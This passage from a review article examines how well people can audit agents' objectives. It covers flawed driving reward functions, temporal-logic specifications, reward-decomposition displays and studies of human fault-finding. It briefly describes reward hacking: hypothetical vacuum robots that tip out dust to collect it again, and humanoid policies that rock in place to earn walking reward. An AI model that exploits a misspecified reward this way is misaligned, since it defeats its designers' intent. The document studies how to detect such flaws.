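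| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

All nine functions score a successful trip above a crash, so an agent that can reliably reach its destination has no reason to crash. The flaw matters when the agent isn't sure of arriving, or when something blocks the road. One function, by Chen and colleagues, subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. If the car has to wait behind an obstacle for much more than ten seconds, it loses fewer points by hitting it. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn about the same problem, in which the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash.

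### How much risk a reward accepts

The functions by Isele and by Cai and their colleagues passed the crash comparison, but they still had to pass the check on risk. Every drive carries some chance of a crash, and a reward function implies a chance at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If *G* is the return and *p* is the probability of a successful trip, this *indifference point* satisfies

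$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the reward in the previous section, which gave 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, the equation becomes 0 = 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 50 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the other, or 55 km per crash. A car that crashes every 60 km would therefore earn a higher reward by driving than by staying parked.

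The same calculation gives 0.11 km per crash for Isele and colleagues' reward function and 1.02 km for Cai and colleagues'. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, Cai and colleagues', a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable.

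These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, and Cai and colleagues were training a car to get through crowds on maps 40 metres across, which is far from ordinary driving. The appendix also misstates the return for Cai and colleagues' crash as −515.71, omitting the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The correct figure is about −2,342, which agrees with the published distance of 1.02 km.

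The comparison also shows how far off a penalty can be when people choose it by asking how bad a crash feels compared with a successful trip. The ratio of 2,000 implies about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. To match the sober teenager's caution, the reward function in the worked example would need to give about −75,000 for a crash instead of −50.

Designers have a reason to avoid such numbers. An agent that is still learning crashes often, and under a huge penalty it may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They argue that the true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. This seems right in principle, but they did not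 test either remedy. Their audit checks whether a reward sets the right priorities, but agents can fail to learn even from a reward that does, as happened with one of the Hungry-Thirsty rewards.

### What peer review does and doesn't prove

The researchers could read their own reward functions, and these papers had all passed peer review. This resembles an experiment in which many experts read the rewards and none caught the flaws, though it may not count as one.

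But most reviewers didn't have enough information to do the calculation. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, its discounting of later rewards, the length of its time steps and the conditions that ended a drive. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors. The exception was the paper by Liang and colleagues. Its reviewers could have worked out that a crash scores 16,900 and a parked car 0, but nobody asked them whether they did. Perhaps none of them did the calculation, or perhaps one did and thought the result unimportant for research in a simulator.

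The audit had no control group of people who read the same functions without the checks, so it doesn't show how many flaws careful reading alone would have caught. It also included no reward function known to be sound, and all nine failed the check on risk, so the false alarm rate can't be calculated. The auditors list designing a driving reward that passes the checks as future work. They also invented the checks themselves, so it is unknown whether other people could apply them equally well.

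The auditors found the worst flaws by choosing a few trajectories whose ranking was obvious and adding up the rewards for each. They needed the formulas to calculate these returns, but they could have found the same flaws in a neural network by having it score the same trajectories. Readability helped more with the checks for shaping and for missing or redundant attributes, because those checks depend on knowing what each term measures.

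The auditors also applied this way of thinking to a plausible reward term of their own, which rewards a car for the proportion of the route it completes. They imagined one taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and another that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. The term scores both services equally, although the auditors would much rather use the second.

Similar rewards remain in use. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the safety part of a driving reward is still commonly just a penalty at the moment of collision, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the common terms in work with CARLA. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars get 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for each collision, but can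 keep driving afterward. A crash that ended the trip halfway would score −0.75, less than the 0 for staying parked, so this reward passes the crash comparison. But a car that has one collision and still arrives scores 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked. That may be acceptable for agents that only drive in a simulator, but few people would want it in a real car.

The method also works outside driving. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the standard rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote two scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the problem lay in the rewards rather than the training.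 The raters were two of the researchers, but most people would agree that rocking in place is not good walking.

### Finding the right situations to test

Comparisons like the one between a crash and a parked car can only find flaws that somebody thought to test for. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but they consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, because driving is so complex. They call for automatic methods and suggest starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

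He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had already built something similar. Their program treats the weights a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the final word. A designer normally tests a reward in a few scenes, so the weights may be right for those scenes and wrong elsewhere. The program assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \mathcal{M}) \propto \exp\left[\beta \sum_i R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i})\right]$$

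Here *w̃* is the set of weights the designer wrote, *w*\* is a guess at the weights the designer really wants, and ξ is the route the car would take under *w̃* in scene *M*ᵢ. β is how careful the program assumes the designer to be. A guess is more plausible if that route scores well under *w*\* in the scenes tested so far. Many guesses usually remain plausible, so the program picks the one of 64 new scenes where the designer's next revision should narrow them most. The designer watches the car drive in that scene and revises the weights.

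Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a simulated motorway with three lanes, two other cars and two traffic cones. They had ten minutes to learn the reward's six features, then worked through four rounds with each of three sources of scenes: the program, random selection, and a rule that favoured nearby cars and cones. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation in new scenes, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations.

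The program was also better than the rule based on nearby obstacles at finding scenes where the experts thought the car drove badly. In some of these scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision without committing any of the seven violations. An automatic count of violations would have missed them, but the experts recognised the bad driving when the program showed them the scenes.

This is good evidence for choosing test scenes cleverly, but little evidence about whether reading a reward function helps people find its flaws. The experts wrote the weights and saw the resulting drives in every condition, and nobody had to find a flaw from the weights alone. The motorway was also very simple, with other cars that never changed speed, and the program needed a simulator that could produce the relevant scenes. Even in this simple setting, the program took four minutes to choose each scene.

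### Building a reward that is easier to check

Designers could also try to avoid these flaws from the start. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure. First, the designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and then finds something measurable to stand for each answer. Next, an algorithm uses a cause-and-effect diagram to choose the cheapest set of measurements that covers them all, which should remove redundant terms. Finally, the designer compares pairs of made-up trips, and each comparison rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations of weights.

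In the last step, the designer has to make the trade-offs that the published driving rewards got wrong. Choosing between a slightly faster trip and a slightly lower risk of a crash is much the same exercise as the auditors did, but it happens before the reward exists. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms, so a reward with few terms wouldn't need many questions.

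Shi and Knox present the method and its mathematics but no experiment, so it's unknown whether people who follow it write better rewards. The procedure assumes every answer is correct. If a designer misjudges one comparison, the program can permanently discard the right weights, and since no later answer can contradict an earlier one, the mistake may go unnoticed.

The designer also still chooses what to measure. One of their examples uses peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) as the measure for the objective of minimising collisions. By that measure, an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian could score worse than a slow collision with one.

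## Judging an agent's rules written in temporal logic

Many of the flaws described so far are hard to see because the reader has to add up rewards over many steps. Designers can spare the reader this arithmetic by writing an agent's rules in *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for stating what must happen and when. A set of such rules is a *specification*. Experiments with specifications resemble an audit more than those with reward functions do, because participants had to decide whether a finished set of rules was good enough to use.

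### One rule in symbols and in English

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes quantities that change over time, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a wall. Suppose the maker of the vacuum robot wants it to clean the room without touching the chair and be back at its dock within half an hour. The maker writes

$$F_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{dock}} < 0.1)\;\wedge\;G_{[0,30]}(d_{\text{chair}} > 0.05)$$

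where the two *d*s are the robot's distances from the dock and the chair in metres. F ("finally") means at some moment in the interval, G ("globally") means at every moment in it, and ∧ means "and". In English, the robot is within 10 cm of its dock at some moment in the first 30 minutes, and it stays more than 5 cm from the chair throughout.

This rule has a flaw. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies it without cleaning anything.

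Specifications and reward functions both define success for an agent, but under a specification each trajectory either passes or fails. A robot vacuum can't make up for scratching a chair by collecting more dust, so its designer doesn't have to decide how many grams of dust would offset a scratch. The robot also gains nothing by dumping dust out and collecting it again. However, all passing trajectories count as equally good, including one in which the robot stays in its dock all evening.

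STL also has a graded score called *robustness*, which measures how much room a trajectory has to spare before it breaks a rule. If the robot must stay at least 5 cm from the chair and never gets closer than 12 cm, its margin is 7 cm. When "and" joins two rules, the score is the smaller of the two margins, so a comfortable margin on one rule still can't offset a failure on the other. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains that robustness lets algorithms search automatically for trajectories that break a rule.

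Researchers call temporal logic specifications interpretable because every symbol has a fixed meaning, a short formula fits on a line or two, and anyone who knows the notation can translate it into English. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

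*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) still describes STL as "intuitive", but warns that translating requirements into it takes significant skill in formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and verify systems.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing test with 62 adults recruited from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. For each specification, participants saw the starting positions and decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy it and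 still lose.

Everyone first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from a set of 60. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each, and Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text.

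On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score 50% on average.

Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all were simple compared with the rules a real robot would need.

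Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations), and Siu and colleagues interpret them as a bias towards approval. The three-answer format complicates this interpretation slightly, because participants got no credit for rejecting a bad specification for the wrong reason, although an auditor who did so would still have stopped it. Participants may therefore have rejected bad specifications more often than their accuracy suggests.

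Siu and colleagues suspect that people approved a specification once they had found one winning plan that satisfied it. But a specification is valid only if no losing plan satisfies it, so people also needed to look for losing plans. In the same way, someone might approve the vacuum robot's rule after picturing the robot cleaning the room and returning to the dock, without checking whether the robot could also follow the rule and fail.

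Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those 13 were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If they had been approving specifications at work, a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which approvals to recheck. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people is a small group, though, and Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. They suggest that people trained to look for rule-breaking, such as auditors, might do better.

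### Practice with and without feedback

If people approve specifications because they stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more plans might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults and a different grid game. A blue piece had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

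A control group gave only their judgements. The other two groups also had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three that won before answering "valid" or one that lost before answering "invalid". In the group with feedback, software checked each route and rejected it if it broke the rules, while the group without feedback could submit any route.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
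|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The practice took about twice as long for little or no gain. But the groups were small, with about 13 to 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the true effect of practice with feedback could be anything from about 6 points worse than the control to 16 points better. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the feedback group. After three failed attempts to produce an acceptable route, participants were allowed to guess, but the researchers marked the guess wrong even if it was right. This happened on eight of the group's 160 questions.

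Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules than people who correctly rejected it. An invalid specification can have many winning routes, so someone could draw three of them correctly, as the exercise required, and still know nothing about the losing ones. Some of the people who correctly rejected a specification had drawn a losing route that broke its rules, which gave them no evidence for their answer.

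One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. The participant was looking for a losing plan, which the exercise required only from people who had already decided to answer "invalid".

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval didn't clearly recur. It may depend on the task or how the question is asked. People in all three groups were again about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

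The rise in accuracy from 45% to 65% can't be attributed to practice, because the control group had none and still scored 62%. The second experiment offered two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50% instead of 33%. It also used a different game, different instructions and participants, and different, longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols). Leaving out eight people who gave up probably also raised the average. Neither 45% nor 65% would be good enough for approving a robot's rules, but the difference between them isn't reliable evidence about how to improve accuracy.

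### Misreadings that recur

The routes that broke the rules suggest that some people misunderstood the formulas themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied such misunderstandings at Brown University. The work began after two of the researchers attended a research talk whose short introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that nobody in the audience pointed out.

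They used *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which is simpler than STL because time passes in steps and every statement is true or false at each step. Over four rounds, they tested students in three successive years of an applied logic course and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. In the last three rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a sequence of steps satisfied a formula.

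One exercise was to write a formula for a red light that is on at exactly one step, which need not be the first. A common wrong answer was

$$F(\text{Red} \wedge X(G(\neg\text{Red})))$$

X means "in the next step" and ¬ means "not", so the formula seems to describe a light that comes on at some point and is off for ever after. Now consider a light that is on, off, on, and then off for good. At the third step, the light is on and never comes on again, so the sequence satisfies the formula even though the light was on twice. F allows any suitable step, but the people who wrote this formula seem to have assumed that it picks out the first step at which the light is on. A correct version has to keep the light off beforehand:

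$$\neg\text{Red}\;U\;(\text{Red} \wedge X(G(\neg\text{Red})))$$

where U means "until". Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. An auditor who shared it would approve the faulty formula.

People also tend to supply an "always" that isn't there. Without a G in front, "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake in the next step" applies only to the very first step of the drive, but a reader may take it as a standing rule. This mistake would also lead an auditor to approve a dangerous rule. In LTL, "*x* until *y*" guarantees that *y* eventually happens, but about half of the students in the second round and nine of the 11 in the fourth thought it didn't. An auditor with this belief could reject a sound rule because it seemed to let the robot wait for ever.

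Both groups made fewer errors when reading formulas than when writing them. Researchers got 15% of the translations into English wrong and 28% of the translations into LTL. Students got about 23% and 47% wrong. These formulas were much shorter than a robot's full specification, but Greenman and colleagues had chosen many of them because they had confused earlier students, so the error rates may not be typical.

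*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same misreadings among users of an online LTL tutor. They got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, and the most common cause was the imaginary "always", at 29% of the errors. The overall error rate is hard to interpret because the tutor gives people more questions on their weak points, but the errors clearly aren't limited to one class.

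### Checking examples instead of formulas

Engineers used specifications long before anyone promoted them as explanations, because a program called a model checker can prove that a system always satisfies a specification or find a case in which it doesn't. A computer could have answered every question in the two STL experiments, because the researchers could define winning in code. They used the games as stand-ins for intentions that are harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". A model checker could prove that the vacuum robot obeys its maker's rule, but a person would still have to notice that the rule doesn't mention dust.

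A person might notice this from examples without reading the formula. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates passages of a driving code, averaging 273 words, into a form of LTL. Its developers found it hard and slow to compare the formulas with the text, so they had a computer generate a shortest sequence of events that violated each formula, and three people judged whether that sequence also violated the driving code. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong, but even if it does, the formula may still permit something else that the code forbids.

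Examples are more informative when the candidate formulas classify them differently. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model generates candidate translations of a requirement. The user then accepts or rejects example sequences, and each answer eliminates about half of the candidates. Narrowing 16 candidates to one would take about four answers, whereas an earlier method that compared candidates in pairs could take 15.

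*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reports a similarly efficient search. When the program compared every rival formula, it identified all 36 targets, using an average of fewer than seven questions after ten initial examples. But a simulated teacher answered the questions and labelled every example correctly. The program discards any formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer from a human teacher could eliminate the correct formula.

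The best evidence from human participants comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, PICK, also generates several candidates and shows the user examples on which they differ. To allow for users' mistakes, PICK eliminates a candidate only after two answers count against it. In early trials, one answer was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate.

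In controlled studies, PICK made people significantly more accurate at choosing access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns for matching text). In the LTL study, novices using PICK did as well as people with training in the field. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that these novices knew essentially no LTL and only classified example sequences. They made a median of 8 to 13 classifications, depending on the problem.

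This is encouraging, but the participants were choosing among candidates for a requirement that someone had already put into words. If the vacuum robot's maker never mentions dust, every candidate may leave it out, and examples that distinguish the candidates won't reveal the omission. Also, any finite set of examples that fits "the light is always on" also fits "the light is on for the first *n* steps" if *n* is large enough, so the program has to limit which formulas it considers.

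PICK still depends on the formulas, because their meaning is exact enough for a program to calculate where two of them disagree. The novices in the LTL study benefited from this without having to read a formula.

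## Game players shown an agent's reward in parts

Many trained agents already estimate the reward totals that people struggle to work out from a reward function. For each possible action, such an agent stores a *Q-value*, the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. People can't tell from this number alone which gains and losses the agent expects. *Reward decomposition* divides the number into named parts. In a war game, these might be territory, damage to the enemy and damage to the agent's own side. A display can then show the parts as bars for each possible action.

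### Splitting one choice into bars

The parts add up to the whole because rewards do. If Q_c(s, a) counts only the expected rewards of type *c* after action *a* in situation *s*, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Researchers first split rewards into parts to speed up learning. They later used the parts to explain agents' decisions because, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out, a single total hides the good and bad consequences behind a decision.

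Suppose the vacuum robot must choose between the living room and the hallway. It expects the following rewards, ignoring discounting:

| | Living room | Hallway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Time | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Collisions | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| **Total** | **20** | **19** | **+1** |

The robot picks the living room to collect another 20 grams of dust, even though it expects to hit the furniture 3.6 times on average (the −18, at 5 points per collision). Its owner would probably prefer a clean hallway and undamaged chairs, but the choice looks harmless from the totals alone, which are 20 and 19. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the last column a Reward Difference eXplanation, a comparison of two actions for each type of reward.

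The reward function already showed the penalty of 5. The bars add an estimate of how many collisions the robot will have despite that penalty, which someone reading only the weights would have to work out themselves.

### Bars, saliency maps, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University recruited 124 people to test such bars in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Most had some experience of strategy games, and the researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses the same experiment further.

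The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects and had to attack one of them on each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants predicted the agent's target before each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw bars for six types of reward, saliency maps of what the agent was focusing on, or both. Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned each lab session, which had one to six people, to one of these conditions.

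At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. A description earned full marks if it included four facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both the bars and the maps scored about 23 points higher, out of 100, than people who saw neither. People who saw only the bars didn't score significantly higher than people who saw neither. But on average, people who saw the bars, with or without the maps, scored higher than people who didn't see the bars.

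These marks measure understanding of how the designers wanted the agent to behave, with only a small bonus for noticing anything beyond that. But the agent had a real fault, which Anderson and colleagues called paranoia. Its bars often showed large expected losses from hurting friends, even for attacks on enemies, although it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other target.

The fault came from the way the agent learned. After each turn, it updated every part of its estimate by

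$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')]$$

where α, set at 0.1, is the size of the adjustment, and *a′* is the action the agent takes next. During training, some of those actions were random, so that the agent would try new things. The share of random actions fell from 90% to 10%. If half of the objects on each map are friendly, an agent that acts randomly 10% of the time will attack a friend on 5% of its turns. With γ at 0.9, all later turns together count for about nine, so the estimate includes nearly half an attack on a friend. The finished agent no longer acts randomly, so it expects losses that it will almost never suffer.

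Only eight of the 124 participants described this fault. All eight had seen the bars, and they made up about one in eight of the people who had. One of them, the participant with the highest score, explained that the agent had come to value its own destruction because a long life would eventually force it to attack its friends. This is some evidence that bars help people find faults, but the comparison was hardly fair, because the fault was in the numbers behind the bars and people who weren't shown the bars had little chance of seeing it. Others may have noticed the fault but not mentioned it, because they were asked how the agent worked, not what was wrong with it.

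The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, probably because none of the six reward types covered them. At all three decisions with an enemy tank on the map, people who had seen bars also predicted the agent's choice more often than people who hadn't, though at two of the three no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. A missing reward type may be easier to notice when each of the others has its own bar. But these participants were predicting what the agent would do, and nobody asked them whether it should ignore tanks.

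People who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation. People ran out of time 27 times, 17 of them in the group that saw both displays. At three decisions, that group predicted worst and the group that saw neither display predicted best, a sign of information overload.

### A review procedure for finding faults

People may need to be told how to search a display as well as what it means. The US Army developed the *after-action review* to debrief soldiers, who discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted it for people assessing an AI agent and called the result AAR/AI.

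Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then tested whether the procedure helps (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which each side buys troops to attack the other's two bases. The agent chose its purchases by predicting the opponent's reply, the resulting state of the battle and its own chance of winning.

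Everyone saw the same display, with these predictions for five possible purchases. The display split the chance of winning into eight parts, because each of the four bases could decide the game in two ways, by being the first to fall or by having the least health at the end. This was another decomposed reward, and a simple one, since the agent only had to win.

The display contained ten bugs. Khanna and colleagues found them by searching the agent's predictions for contradictions and violations of the game's rules, then exaggerated nine of them to make them easier to notice. In one, a damaged base regained health, which the game doesn't allow. In another, the predicted chance of winning was over 99% if the agent bought one marine but 0.1% if it bought two.

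A coin flip determined which participants used the review procedure. Those who did had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They also had to answer similar questions about each problem they reported, and could label the problems. They had to finish one row of the display before starting another. The control group could move around the display freely and answered fewer questions. Each correct report earned one point for locating a bug and one for describing it.

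| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Credit earned for the ten bugs (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Credit earned per report (precision) | 18% | 12% |

The procedure improved recall by a large amount, probably between 9 and 22 percentage points. People who used it did better on all ten bugs, and their average recall was about three times as high as that of people who didn't. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio.

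Even so, people who used the procedure missed about three quarters of the bugs, despite the exaggeration and despite knowing that the agent would lose and that they were looking for problems. Most of their reports also earned no credit. Some repeated a bug the person had already reported, and others may have been fair criticisms of the agent's strategy that didn't match any of the ten bugs, so the precision figures understate how sensible the reports were. Khanna and colleagues didn't ask participants to approve the sound parts of the display, so the study has no false alarm rate to compare with the recall.

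The procedure didn't significantly raise any of the five workload ratings, though 14 people skipped that questionnaire. People who used the procedure spent significantly longer on the task. The extra time, the labels, and the rule about finishing each row may each explain part of their success, because the experiment tested them all together.

The coin flip makes this good evidence about the procedure, but it isn't evidence about the display, because both groups saw it. Anderson and colleagues randomised the display but mainly measured understanding. A direct test would give the bars to a random half of the participants and ask everyone to find faults. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a similar trial, in which 37 people received explanations, 33 did not, and both groups tried to identify why an agent had made a mistake. But the explanations weren't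 decomposed rewards.

### Ranking damaged agents

In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which four in a row wins on a 9 × 4 board. They then deliberately made five worse copies by adding random noise to one layer of the network. In a tournament where each agent played 5,000 games, the original won 4,470 and the worst copy won 503.

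Ten people had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They watched games, followed a version of the review procedure after each one, and could consult three charts of how highly an agent rated each square. Each rating was a single score, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so the study didn't test decomposed rewards.

Two people ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the right place, compared with one for random guessing, and most of their mistakes were off by one place. They had the most trouble with the third and fourth agents, which were closely matched, with the third beating the fourth in only 526 of 1,000 games.

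Participants could also see who won, and that may have helped them more than the charts did. The four who went quickly through many games placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, and both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied fewer games in more depth averaged two. One of them ranked the best agent third after seeing it play only one game, which it lost. Everyone had the same charts and followed the same procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of either from the effect of counting wins.

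It also provides little evidence about flawed rewards, because random noise makes an agent play badly, while an agent trained on a flawed reward may pursue the wrong goal skilfully. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a slightly more similar fault. Its simulated car drove normally until a particular event switched it to a different policy, and participants had to identify the event. But only 13 people took part, and they were looking for a change in behaviour, not a flaw in the reward.

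### A bad estimate or a bad reward

The bars show the reward an agent expects, which depends on its estimates as well as its reward function. The vacuum robot's −18 for collisions could mean that the penalty is too low to keep it away from the chairs. It could also mean that the robot bumped into chairs at random during training and still expects to, just as the tank expected to hurt its friends. If the robot would really hit the chairs, its owner should raise the penalty. Otherwise, a higher penalty would only keep it out of a room that it can clean safely.

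Nobody can tell these cases apart by looking at the bars. The owner could let the robot clean the living room several times and count the collisions. A forecast of when each event should happen would make this easier to check. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) propose dividing an agent's expected outcomes by time step and argue that this also helps designers adjust the reward.

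The bars can also look fine when the reward is flawed. If the robot hasn't discovered that it can tip out dust and collect it again, its estimates won't include the trick. Once it has, the bars for the next hour will show 300 points for dust in a room that normally yields about 40 grams, which should be much easier to notice than the loophole in the three weights. But people can't use the bars to find the mistake before training, because the robot has to learn the trick first.

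A chart of the reward's parts also has no bar for something the designer forgot, such as noise at night. The explanations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* identify the features that a robot's reward leaves uncertain, but they can include only features the robot already represents.

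## Transparent apartment-price models with known mistakes

In the experiments with reward functions, every group could see the weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) compared people who could and couldn't see the workings of a simpler kind of model. In four experiments with 3,800 members of the American public, they showed people the same predicted apartment prices and randomly chose who could also see how the model calculated them. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

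### The same prices, with and without the weights

The apartments were on New York's Upper West Side. One version of the model used only two features:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The price model is a short list of weights, like the simplest readable rewards. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts a price of $1,015,000, which the display rounded to $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

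Another version kept these weights and added six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues picked apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded price, so that people's answers would differ only because of what they could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group saw the weights of a two-feature model, and another saw the weights of an eight-feature model. Two more groups knew how many features the model used but not the weights, and the last group had no model. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms.

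Participants practised on ten apartments. They saw the model's prediction for each one, estimated the price, and then learned what the apartment had sold for. They then worked through twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

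### Simulating the model and following it

These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

| | Two weights visible | Eight weights visible | Two features, weights hidden | Eight features, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
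| Error in own estimate of the price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |

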